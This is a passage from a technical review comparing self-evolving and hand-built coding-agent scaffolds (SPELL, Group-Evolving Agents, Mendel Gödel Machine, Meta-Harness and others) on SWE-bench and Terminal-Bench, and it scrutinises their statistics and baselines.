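The SWE-agent score comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, those runs had a 250-turn limit and no cost limit. Live-SWE-agent had a $3 cap and spent an average of $0.73 per task, so the limits didn't put SWE-agent at a disadvantage.

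SWE-agent's scores on this benchmark have varied widely, though. Scale Labs first reported 23.3% for SWE-agent with GPT-5, while the later leaderboard lists 36.3% with GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists a SWE-agent run from 2026 at 50.5%, well above Live-SWE-agent's score. It also lists 43.0% for mini-SWE-agent, a baseline that Xia and colleagues did not include on this benchmark.

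*Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, from Meta and Harvard, that beat Live-SWE-agent by a wider margin on the same model. Its design was partly automated. A meta-agent started from a description of the desired assistant and assembled prompts, tools and settings from a human-built toolkit. It then tested the result, examined the failures and revised the design until performance leveled off. Unlike Live-SWE-agent, the Confucius Code Agent had its tools before it began the benchmark.

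| Base model | Other scaffold | Its resolve rate | Confucius Code Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Live-SWE-agent | 45.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic's own | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI's own | 56.0% | 59.0% |

The lead over Live-SWE-agent is about 50 tasks, or 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The leads on the other three models are only 0.9 to 1.2 standard errors each.

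Wong and colleagues attribute all these gains to the scaffold because every agent had the same environment. But they can't have controlled the environment for the last two rows, where the opposing scores come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reports. The size of the lead also depends on which hand-built run they chose. The 9-point lead would shrink to 2 points against the 50.5% that Wizwand lists for SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With Claude Opus 4.5, Terminus 2, a hand-built agent with only a terminal, scores 51.4% in the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, 3 points below the Confucius Code Agent.

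To estimate the meta-agent's contribution, Wong and colleagues replaced the tools it had refined with simple ones for editing files and running commands. On 100 tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the score fell from 51.0% to 44.0%, a drop of about one standard error. One of the refined tools again deals with failed edits. When the text to be replaced doesn't match the file, the model gets the closest match, the differences, and an instruction to correct its request instead of switching to sed. The experiment compared the refined tools only with simple ones, so it doesn't show whether the meta-agent did better than human developers would have done with the same test results.

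The Confucius Code Agent can also carry information from one session to the next, which Live-SWE-agent can't. Wong and colleagues had it take notes on 151 tasks and then attempt the same tasks again with the notes available. The notes cut average token use from 104,000 to 93,000 but raised the resolve rate only from 53.0% to 54.4%, or two tasks, even though the agent had already seen the problems.

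### SPELL, where the model writes the control program

In Live-SWE-agent, a fixed loop still calls the model after every command and decides which parts of the history it sees. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, hands this job to the model as well. The model's reply is itself a program, written in a purpose-built language called SPELL, a dialect of Lisp. A run proceeds as follows:

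1. The scaffold starts with a short program that contains the task and a call to the model.
2. The model continues the program. It can write notes, define functions and request commands.
3. The scaffold runs the program. Only the last expression can affect anything outside it, for example by reading a file, running a command or calling the model.
4. That expression typically runs some commands, adds the results to the program's text and calls the model again, with the new text as its prompt.

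Earlier actions remain in the text, but the scaffold doesn't repeat them because they are no longer the last expression. The model writes the code that builds its next prompt, so it can also delete material it no longer needs, such as a long file listing.

O'Connor proves that a model could in principle set up any computable control loop this way, so the choice of loop can be left entirely to the model. The proof doesn't imply that SPELL agents can do more than other agents, because people could write any of the same loops by hand.

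O'Connor compared SPELL with mini-SWE-agent and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. All three used GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting. They attempted the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and the 80 in Terminal-Bench 1.1, where an agent works on a command line and hidden tests check the result.

| Agent on GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Lite (300) | Total cost | Terminal-Bench 1.1 (80) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
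| SPELL | 171 (57.0%) | $102.12 | 36 (45.0%) | $25.72 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 168 (56.0%) | $86.57 | 44 (55.0%) | $30.71 |
| Codex CLI | 172 (57.3%) | $161.82 | 39 (48.8%) | $46.96 |

SPELL and mini-SWE-agent each had one hour per task and could spend up to $10 per task on SWE-bench Lite and $5 on Terminal-Bench. Codex CLI had no spending cap, but this made little difference because it never spent more than $10 on a SWE-bench Lite task, and at the medium setting it went over $5 on only one Terminal-Bench task.

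O'Connor's paper reports paired tests, unlike the papers discussed so far. Each p-value below is the probability that fair coin tosses would split the disagreements at least that unevenly.

| Benchmark | Both solved | Only SPELL | Only mini-SWE-agent | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 155 | 16 | 13 | 116 | 0.711 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.1 | 35 | 1 | 9 | 35 | 0.0215 |

On SWE-bench Lite, the two agents had different results on only 29 tasks, so the 95% range for the true difference runs from SPELL being about 2.5 points worse to about 4.5 points better. Separate samples of 300 tasks would give a much wider range. On Terminal-Bench, mini-SWE-agent's ten-point lead would be 1.3 standard errors if the scores were treated as separate samples. The paired test gives stronger evidence for the lead because SPELL solved almost nothing that mini-SWE-agent missed.

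SPELL and Codex CLI did not differ significantly on either benchmark at the medium setting. At the high setting, Codex CLI improved to 185 solved tasks on SWE-bench Lite, while SPELL stayed at 171. O'Connor did not run mini-SWE-agent at that setting. With Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, SPELL and Anthropic's Claude Code each solved 42 tasks for about $55.

SPELL's clearest advantage over Codex CLI is that it uses fewer tokens. On SWE-bench Lite at the medium setting, it used a third as many, at least partly because the model removed old material from its prompts. It cost only 37% less because it generated more output tokens, which cost far more than repeated input. Mini-SWE-agent cost 15% less than SPELL on SWE-bench Lite but 19% more on Terminal-Bench.

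SPELL's results might improve if models had practice with it. GPT-5.4 had to learn an unfamiliar language from the prompt, while OpenAI had probably trained it to work well with Codex CLI. Mini-SWE-agent's prompt also set out a workflow for fixing problems in code, which SPELL's default prompt lacked. When O'Connor added a workflow of researching, planning, implementing and checking, SPELL's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 36 to 40, with eight tasks gained and four lost. That difference could easily be chance, but if real, it would close half the gap to mini-SWE-agent. The model could have looked up this workflow at any time but did not in any of the 1,125 recorded runs of the main experiment.

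The model made little use of its freedom in other ways too. In 898 recorded runs on SWE-bench Lite, it never divided a task among copies of itself. It mostly recreated the ordinary loop of commands and results, ran several commands at once, and pruned its prompts, which O'Connor's instructions had encouraged. GPT-5.4 can write more elaborate programs when a task demands it. It succeeded in all eight attempts when asked to run a sealed-bid auction among three copies of itself. The near-tie on SWE-bench Lite is therefore between a simple loop that people wrote and a similar one that the model wrote from scratch for each task.

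## Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine against published scores

Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine, both from 2026, return to searching for a better scaffold before the test. Unlike the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, they let an agent learn from other agents' runs as well as its own. Both teams ran an older search method for comparison, but they took scores for hand-built agents from leaderboards instead of running those agents themselves. All of the leaderboard scores came from agents using a different base model, GPT-5.

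### How a group of agents shares experience

In a Darwin Gödel Machine search, every new agent has a single parent. If one branch invents a good search tool and another invents a good way to retry failed patches, no agent has both until one branch happens to reinvent the other's idea. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, select two parents in each round and let both learn from their combined record:

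1. The control program gives every agent in the archive a score of α × √novelty and picks the two highest. α is the share of tasks the agent solves. Novelty measures how far its pattern of solved and failed tasks differs from those of the four most similar agents.
2. For each parent, the program collects all past changes to its code, plus its patch, log and test result for one task it failed.
3. A helper model, OpenAI's o1, reads the material from both parents and proposes changes to each.
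4. Each parent edits its own code, which gives two children. Those that work enter the archive.

The square root keeps novelty from outweighing performance, but novelty can still determine which agent scores higher when their performance is similar. For example, an agent that solves 40% of the tasks with a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.24, while one that solves 50% with a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20.

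### The group search against a Darwin search

For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot. In both methods, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the tasks and edited the agents for the first two-thirds of the SWE-bench search and the first half of the Polyglot search, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both for the rest.

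The group search reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the Darwin search 56.7%, but the scores seem to come from different task sets. Weng and colleagues tested agents on 10 tasks, then on 50 more, and ran only the best two on all 500. A score of 71.0% matches 355 of 500 tasks but no whole number out of 60, while 56.7% matches 34 of 60 but no whole number out of 500. The group search probably leads regardless of this difference, since among the scores that fit 60 tasks, its third-best agent solved 38 and the third-best from the Darwin search solved 29.

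On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%, or 53 and 41 tasks solved if both are out of 60. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen, but each score comes from a single search.

Weng and colleagues attribute the lead to sharing. The best agent from the group search combined eight of the nine tool changes they identified as most useful, compared with five for the best Darwin agent. But the two methods also choose parents differently, and no experiment separates the effect of the selection rule from that of sharing. In another test, the researchers planted bugs in an agent's scaffold. The group search repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average and the Darwin search in 5.0, but the group search had the advantage of pairing the broken agent with a working one.

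The Darwin agent was also a weak baseline. It scored 56.7%, below the 59.5% that the original Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent reached on 200 tasks with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The group search's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench is also hard to interpret because the search switched from Haiku to the stronger Sonnet partway through. Weng and colleagues list the gain from each of the seven changes behind the best agent, but the list doesn't show when the model changed. The listed gains also add up to 60 points, more than the total rise of 51.

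### Claude in the evolved agent, GPT-5 in the hand-built ones

Weng and colleagues conclude that their agents match or surpass the best human designs. They compare their agents with OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified and Aider on Polyglot, using the scores that each had reached with GPT-5. The evolved agents presumably ran on Sonnet 4.5, the model in use at the end of the search.

| Agent | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, one try |
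|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 88.3% (apparently 60 tasks) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, new run | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.7% (apparently 60 tasks) | 68.3% (apparently 60 tasks) |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| Aider | GPT-5, high reasoning setting | – | 52.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified with Sonnet 4.5, the published scores are 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent, 74.6% for OpenHands and 76.0% for SWE-agent. The evolved agent, using the same model, solved two more tasks than mini-SWE-agent, 18 fewer than OpenHands and 25 fewer than SWE-agent. The runs may have had different limits, and the largest gap is only 1.8 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent samples. Still, the scores don't support the claim that the search matched the best human designs. The changes behind the best evolved agent added 9,663 lines of code, and it performed about as well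 as mini-SWE-agent.

The near-tie between the evolved agent and OpenHands is probably due in large part to their different models. OpenHands, running on GPT-5, scored 6.8 points more than mini-SWE-agent did on the same model. The evolved agent, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored only 0.4 points more than mini-SWE-agent did on that model. In mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.5 scored almost 6.8 points more than GPT-5.

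The evolved agent's 36-point lead over Aider on Polyglot depends on counting only the first try, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison. With two tries, Aider with GPT-5 reaches 88.0%, almost the same as the evolved agent's score. The two agents' scores also come from different models and apparently different task sets. Running Aider with Sonnet 4.5 on the same 60 tasks, and scoring it after each try, would have shown how much of the lead comes from the scaffold.

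### Three kinds of edit in the Mendel Gödel Machine

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, keep the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, which favors agents whose descendants do well. They change what the model sees when it edits an agent. Their system has three kinds of edit, with names from genetics:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed run, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses two runs by the same agent on different tasks, at least one of them a failure. The model looks for a weakness that recurs, which is more likely to be a fault in the scaffold than an accident of one task.
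- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses two agents' runs on the same task. If one agent succeeded, the model edits the other, with the successful run as a guide. If both failed, it edits the one with the better overall record.

In hybridization, the model has to identify what the successful agent did differently and write its own version, because the program doesn't copy code from one agent to another. In one case, two early agents failed a JavaScript exercise called queen-attack. A descendant of one learned to read test files closely before writing code, and solved it. The search later used a run from that branch to guide an edit in a separate branch, and the resulting agent solved the exercise too.

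The comparison edits use runs already in the archive, so they require no extra tests. When all three kinds of edit are possible, the program chooses each of the two comparison edits 45% of the time and clonal mutation 10%. The system can also test agents more often on tasks that earlier agents failed. But in the experiments, Liu and colleagues gave those tasks the same weight as any other, so this feature had no effect.

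A simplified example shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a scaffold has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and every task needs five of them. After one failure with a single cause, the model has a one-in-five chance of guessing which feature is wrong. If two failures share that cause, the faulty feature must be one that both tasks need. Two tasks that both need the faulty feature have only 1.16 features in common on average, so a guess is right at least 86% of the time.

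This argument assumes that the failures have the same cause and that the model can tell which features each task needs, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran simulations in which they set comparison edits to fix faults up to twice as often as clonal mutation. The Mendel search came out ahead, but its lead over the Huxley search disappeared when they removed that advantage. The experiments have to test whether real comparisons lead to better edits.

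### Mendel and Huxley on the same Qwen model

Both searches began with the same agent and used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for editing and solving. Each had 200 tests and 24 edits. The searches took about the same time, and their edits used similar numbers of tokens. This makes it one of the better controlled comparisons of search methods in this literature.

Liu and colleagues then ran the agents from the Polyglot search on samples from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repository tasks in nine languages other than Python. The percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

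| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from SWE-bench Verified | 41 (68.3%) | 44 (73.3%) | 47 (78.3%) |
| 59 from Polyglot | 30 (50.8%) | 46 (77.9%) | 55 (93.2%) |
| 60 from SWE-bench Pro | 10 (16.7%) | 8 (13.3%) | 16 (26.7%) |
| 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual | 25 (41.7%) | 26 (43.3%) | 33 (55.0%) |

Liu and colleagues describe the Polyglot set as 60 tasks, but the percentages fit only 59, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's own experiments.

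The three-task lead on SWE-bench Verified is about 0.6 standard errors if the scores are separate samples. With another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Mendel search led by one task, 25 to 24, from a starting score of 20. One passage in the appendix gives 61.7% for the score listed as 78.3% in the tables. If the lower figure were right, the search would have made the agent worse.

The nine-task lead on Polyglot is much stronger evidence. The Mendel agent failed four tasks, so the Huxley agent solved at most four that the Mendel agent did not. An exact paired test is therefore significant at the 5% level for every possible split of the tasks that only one agent solved.

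That test accounts for chance in the tasks but not for luck in the search, which could matter a lot with only 24 edits. Liu and colleagues also ran the Mendel search without each kind of comparison edit in turn. It solved 47 tasks without reaction-norm mutation and 44 without hybridization, compared with 46 for the Huxley search, which has neither. Adding either kind of edit alone therefore brought no clear benefit over the Huxley search, while adding both solved nine more tasks. The two kinds may need each other, or the full search may have happened to find one very good edit that the other three searches missed. Repeating each search several times would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues say that cost limited how often they could repeat them.

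The agent found by the search also does well on tasks that were not used to select it, however much luck was involved in finding it. On the full Polyglot benchmark, it solved 210 of 225 tasks (93.3%), about the same rate as on the search tasks. On the Pro and Multilingual samples together, it solved 49 of 120, compared with 35 for the starting agent and 34 for the Huxley agent. Each gap is about two standard errors.

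### The claim to surpass GPT-5

Liu and colleagues write that with the evolved agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored higher than GPT-5 on Polyglot despite having about 117 times fewer parameters. The ratio relies on an outside estimate of GPT-5's size. GPT-5's score of 88.0% comes from LLM Stats and matches its two-try score in Aider. The evolved agent solved about 12 more tasks than GPT-5, a gap of roughly two standard errors.

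The model and the scaffold both changed, and so did the rules. GPT-5 had Aider's usual second try. The evolved agent submits once but does much more before that:

1. Qwen reads the exercise's existing code and test files and lists the classes, function signatures and exact error messages that they require.
2. It writes a solution and checks it against the list.
3. The scaffold runs the tests and shows Qwen the output if they fail, for up to five rounds.

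The comparison with GPT-5 depends on which tests the evolved agent reads and runs. Liu and colleagues say the agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search. But they also describe the evolved agent as running "the task's test suite", and in the queen-attack case they credit it with taking expected values and error messages from the tests. It is unclear from their description whether these were the grading tests. If they were, Qwen had access from the start to information that Aider's model gets only after a failed first try. If they were other tests, the evolved agent had the harder task.

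The five rounds may matter less than they appear to. In the printed code, the scaffold searches the test output for the words "exit code" followed by a number, and treats the tests as passed if it finds none. Common test runners such as pytest don't normally print those words. Unless the shell tool adds them, the loop would usually stop after one round even when tests had failed. Most of the improvement would then have come from reading the files carefully beforehand.

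One-try scores show how much the rules affect this comparison. Weng and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 52.0% on its first try in Aider. Qwen scored 50.8% in the Mendel search's starting agent, although on only 59 tasks. If these scores were comparable, as ranking the evolved agent above GPT-5 assumes, a small model in a simple agent with a shell would have roughly matched GPT-5 before any evolution.

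Liu and colleagues also ran the evolved agent with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it solved 96.9% of Polyglot. They report no Polyglot score for the starting agent or a hand-built agent with that model, so the scaffold's contribution to the result is unknown.

### Hand-built agents on the same Qwen model

The comparison lacks a run of a hand-built agent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Polyglot under the same rules. The closest substitute is a score in the developer's documentation for *little-coder* (itayinbarr, 2026), a hand-built agent designed around small models. Running on a laptop with a compressed version of the same Qwen model, little-coder scored 78.7% (177 of 225 tasks).

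The evolved agent solved 33 more tasks than little-coder, a gap of 4.6 standard errors. Compression may have made little-coder fail some tasks, while the rules on retries may have helped it. itayinbarr's *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent* describes an earlier run with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B that allowed two tries and showed the failed tests' output before the second. If the later run had the same rule, the evolved agent solved more tasks with one submission than little-coder did with two. That would be a good result for the search, provided the search hadn't read the grading tests.

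The earlier experiment also included Aider, using the same model and giving both agents two tries. Aider solved 43 tasks (19.1%), while little-coder averaged 45.6% over two runs. In the run used for the task-by-task comparison, little-coder solved 101 tasks, including 69 that Aider failed, and Aider solved 11 that little-coder failed. The gap is 6.5 standard errors in a paired test. Without its second try, little-coder would still have averaged 37.6%, about twice Aider's two-try score.

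Some of little-coder's changes are simple, such as cutting off long reasoning and making the model edit an existing file rather than overwrite it. The experiment shows that the performance of hand-built agents can differ enormously on a small model. A search that beats Aider with such a model therefore may not have beaten the best agent people can build for that model.

Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified with an in-house scaffold that has only a shell and file-editing tools. The other three hand-built scores below are for the same model and come from Lego-X's page for *qwen3_5_35b_a3b_cc_200k_rl*, a coding model trained from an earlier Qwen. Neither source includes results for SWE-agent or mini-SWE-agent.

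| Agent on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 60 | 78.3% |
| Alibaba's in-house scaffold | full benchmark | 73.4% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 60 | 73.3% |
| OpenHands | full benchmark | 67.4% |
| Claude Code | full benchmark | 63.4% |
| OpenCode | full benchmark | 60.6% |

The Mendel agent's lead is 0.9 standard errors over Alibaba's scaffold and 1.9 over OpenHands. The search used all 60 of its tasks, so some of the lead may be selection bias. Alibaba ran Qwen at a temperature of 1.0, as Liu and colleagues did, while Lego-X used 0.7 and a limit of 200 turns. These differences may partly explain why a plain scaffold did better than OpenHands.

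Alibaba's scaffold scored higher than the Mendel agent on the benchmarks used to test transfer. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 67.2%, compared with the Mendel agent's 55.0% on the sample of 60, a gap of about 1.7 standard errors. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 49.5% and the Mendel agent scored 26.7%.

The Pro scores are less comparable, because Alibaba first corrected some faulty tasks. If it had repaired all of the 30% of tasks that OpenAI considers broken, and those tasks had been unsolvable before, its scaffold would have scored about 35% on the original version. The Mendel sample is also uneven, since 15 of its 60 tasks come from one project, the email client Tutanota. Even so, the search improved the agent on both benchmarks, but not to the level that a basic hand-built scaffold reached with the same model.

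## Automatically improved and hand-built agents on Terminal-Bench 2

Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes on a command line, and several comparisons from 2026 use it alongside or instead of SWE-bench. The most direct comparison on a single model is between Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built agent, and a version of it improved by an automatic search called Meta-Harness. The improved version scored 1.7 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.9 points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5, on the same tasks the search had used. Most of the larger gains on this benchmark involve extra attempts, human help or a different model.

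### The tasks and the role of luck

Each task gives the agent a written instruction, a time limit and a container with files and software. Hidden tests check the result, as in the older version 1.1, on which O'Connor tested SPELL. The tasks include configuring web servers, cleaning up a Git history, training models and compiling software from source. Four tasks are labeled easy, 55 medium and 30 hard.

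*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) notes that SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably separates the best systems, which is one reason for the move to Terminal-Bench 2. Terminal-Bench 2 also shows large differences between scaffolds. With Opus 4.6, the hand-built agents in the Meta-Harness paper score between 58.0% and 81.8%. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), every entry on the official leaderboard must attempt each task five times and may not change the limits on time, processors or memory.

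Repeated runs of a simple agent show roughly how much luck affects the scores. In *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0*, such an agent attempted every task five times with Opus 4.6. It always solved 52 tasks, sometimes solved 21 and never solved the other 16. These counts imply a standard error of about 2.5 points for one pass through the benchmark, and about 1.5 points for the gap between two five-pass averages. Both figures cover only luck in the runs, so it is more uncertain whether a lead would hold on other terminal tasks.

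### The Claude Haiku 4.5 table

*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares seven systems that all solve the tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The paper's own system keeps the scaffold fixed and improves a shared set of notes. Agents post what they learned from each attempt, other agents reply with evidence for or against it, and the model condenses the discussion into advice for later agents.

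| Agent | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Origin of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 13.9% | – | leaderboard |
| Terminus 2 | 28.3% | 62.9% | leaderboard |
| mini-SWE-agent | 29.8% | – | leaderboard |
| Terminus-KIRA | 33.7% | 74.7% | leaderboard |
| Goose | 35.5% | – | leaderboard |
| Meta-Harness | 37.6% | 76.4% | Meta-Harness paper |
| Shared notes | 43.8% | – | run by Wang, Yoon and colleagues |

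Of the seven Haiku scores, only the 43.8% is new. Wang, Yoon and colleagues copied the other six from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which had taken the five hand-built agents' scores from the leaderboard. The Opus scores also come from *Meta-Harness*.

The shared-notes system had different rules from the others. It ran for ten rounds, and in each round a new agent attempted every task that was still unsolved, using notes from earlier attempts at that task. Its 43.8% score therefore appears to count every task solved within ten tries, while the leaderboard scores are averages over single tries.

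Extra tries raise scores substantially on this benchmark. The simple agent on Opus 4.6 solved about 66% of the tasks per pass, but 73 of the 89 (82%) at least once in five passes. The shared-notes system's 6-point lead over Meta-Harness could therefore come entirely from its extra tries. Giving mini-SWE-agent ten tries per task with Haiku 4.5 would show how much the notes add.

OpenHands is also a weak baseline here. It scored less than half as much as mini-SWE-agent, although it had outscored mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

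### How Meta-Harness improved Terminus-KIRA

Meta-Harness, from Stanford and two partners, has a simpler search than the Gödel machines, with no formula for choosing a parent:

1. A helper, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, looks through a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every earlier version.
2. The helper decides what to change and writes a new version of the scaffold.
3. A separate program checks that the new version runs, tests it on benchmark tasks and adds the results to the folder.

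Lee and colleagues describe a ten-round run of the search on Terminal-Bench 2, which began with two hand-built agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. Every agent produced in the first six rounds scored below Terminus-KIRA. The first two versions fixed plausible bugs but also included an instruction for the agent to clean up after itself. In the third round, Opus concluded that this instruction made the agent delete things it still needed. Removing the instruction recovered most of the lost score.

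In the seventh round, Opus left the existing code unchanged and added one step. Before the first call to the model, the scaffold runs a shell command that lists the working folder, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. The output goes into the prompt and saves the model two to four turns of exploring its environment. This was the best version, and it added about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA.

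The search contributed those 80 lines. Terminus-KIRA's human developers had already raised its score 11.8 points above Terminus 2's with Opus and 5.4 points above it with Haiku. The further gain of 1.7 points with Opus is about 1.1 standard errors. The further gain of 3.9 points with Haiku is at least 1.2 standard errors. This is a lower bound because it treats every trial as an independent coin toss, which overstates the random variation.

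Selection bias may account for part of both gains, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that this is justified because the benchmark is small and expensive, and human developers also tune their agents on it. They checked the code for task-specific text by hand and with an automated search. The added step looks general and should help wherever an agent starts in an unfamiliar environment.

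The Meta-Harness text classification experiment had stricter controls than the one on Terminal-Bench 2. Every search method could test the same number of candidates, and the final scores came from separate test data. One control generated independent variations of the starting program and kept the best. It scored 44.2% on the search data, compared with 56.7% for Meta-Harness. A similar control on Terminal-Bench 2 would have shown whether reading the logs helped there too.

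A stronger model designed the changes to the Haiku agent, so its 37.6% score did not come from a model improving its own scaffold. Opus both designed the changes to its scaffold and solved the tasks, but it scored below ForgeCode, a hand-built agent listed at 81.8%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code.

### Agentic Harness Engineering against Codex

In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same model, GPT-5.4, to solve the tasks, analyze the logs and edit the scaffold. The model predicted which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break, and the system undid edits that didn't work. The model correctly predicted about half of the fixes but only 11% of the breakages.

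The starting agent, which had only a shell, scored 69.7%. After ten rounds of search, the best version scored 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex, 62.9% for Terminus 2 and 47.2% for OpenCode, presumably on the same model. The starting agent already beat Terminus 2 and OpenCode, so the search was needed only to beat Codex.

The evolved agent leads Codex by 5.1 points. It made two passes over the tasks, while the hand-built agents probably made one each, because their scores match whole numbers of tasks at every difficulty level. If scores vary by chance about as much with GPT-5.4 as with Opus 4.6, the lead is roughly 1.7 standard errors. Some of the lead is probably selection bias, because the evolved agent was the best of ten rounds on these tasks. Some human ideas were also available to the search, because another agent had read public material about coding agents and written a few starting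 skills.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a reduced version of this method on unseen tasks. They removed the agent that reads public material and allowed only five rounds, with one try per task. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, and split its tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best agent and 34 for the final test.

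On the 34 unseen tasks, the evolved agent gained 1.2 points with Opus 4.6, gained nothing with GPT-5.4 and lost 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. This is the most direct test of whether the improvements carry over to new terminal tasks, and there was no sign that they do. However, with so few tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, and the full method might have done better.

The researchers also compared the search with trying each task several times. The starting agent made five attempts and, without access to the hidden tests, submitted the one it judged best. Averaged over the three models, this raised its score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the evolved agent scored 67.4%. However, repeated attempts multiply the cost of every future task, while a search is paid for once, and the comparison leaves out this difference.

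In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also have models edit their own scaffolds, but their main results compare the evolved agents only with minimal starting agents.

### From 65.91% to 76.47% on Claude Opus 4.6

The simple agent in *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* has a shell, a Python tool and a command for submitting its work. After each batch of tasks, a model scores the logs and another agent edits the scaffold, and neither sees the test results. The researchers first let the editing agent change one part of the scaffold at a time, then refined the part whose changes helped most.

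| Change to the agent | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 65.91% |
| Short additions to the prompt | 66.02% |
| Long additions to the prompt | 60.13% |
| Short memory of earlier tasks | 65.11% |
| New tools written by the editor | 59.37% |
| Up to three skills | 70.58% |
| Up to six skills | 72.21% |
| Skills and a curated checklist | 74.27% |
| The same, with a reminder to read the checklist | 76.47% |

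A skill is a short file of advice about one kind of work. The prompt includes only the skill's name and a one-line description until the model opens the file, so skills take up little room. Five searches from the same starting point produced quite different skills, with scores from 69.65% to 74.77% and an average of 72.21%.

The researchers did the last two steps by hand. They wrote the checklist after studying failures on particular benchmark tasks, then added the line telling the model to read it. One item is to check the choice of normalization method, which the model had gotten wrong on a task called pytorch-model-cli. The automatic part of the gain is therefore about 6 points. The researchers also compared around 50 configurations on the same tasks, so the best score probably includes some selection bias.

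The starting agent solved 85.88% of tasks in at least one of five attempts. Reaching that score in practice would require a reliable way to pick the successful attempt. Taken at face value, the improved agent's score with one attempt per task is about halfway between the starting score and 85.88%.

The percentages also seem to come from different task sets. The 85.88% matches 73 of 85 tasks and the 76.47% matches 65 of 85, while 73 of all 89 tasks would be 82.0%. Based on its task counts, the starting agent would score at least 68.7% on those 85 tasks. If the final score of 76.47% covers only those tasks, the total gain is at most 7.8 points, not 10.56.

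The improved agent roughly matches Terminus-KIRA, an established hand-built agent that scored 74.7% on the leaderboard with the same model. The study did not run an established hand-built agent itself.

### Hand-built agents that also keep notes

*PILOT in the Loop* (AllSpark Team, 2026) compares PILOT, OpenCode and Pi, using the same model (GLM-5.1), the same initial skills and the same instruction to record and reuse what they learned. PILOT is an extension of Pi in which a supervisor can redirect a worker mid-task. After a first pass through Terminal-Bench 2, each agent made 20 more, and it kept skills only from successful runs.

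PILOT gained 14.6 points from its first pass to its best, OpenCode gained 7.9 and Pi gained 2.3. With a standard error of 2.5 points per pass, an agent that learned nothing would still score about 4.5 points above its average on the best of 20 passes, through luck. Pi's gain is therefore not evidence of learning, but PILOT's is much too large to be luck.

PILOT's gain may not extend to new tasks, because the agent could use skills recorded while solving a task when it attempted that task again. Still, people designed PILOT's supervisor, and PILOT gained far more than the agent it extends, which suggests that a hand-built scaffold can affect how much an agent learns.

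### Ouroboros against Codex

Ouroboros is an agent that edits its own code, with a panel of models reviewing each change. Razzhigaev and colleagues froze a version for testing, and it scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 5. The closest rivals they name are Claude Code, which scored 83.8% with Claude Fable 5, and Codex, which scored 83.1% with GPT-5.5. Because the models differ, Ouroboros's lead could come from the model, the scaffold or both.

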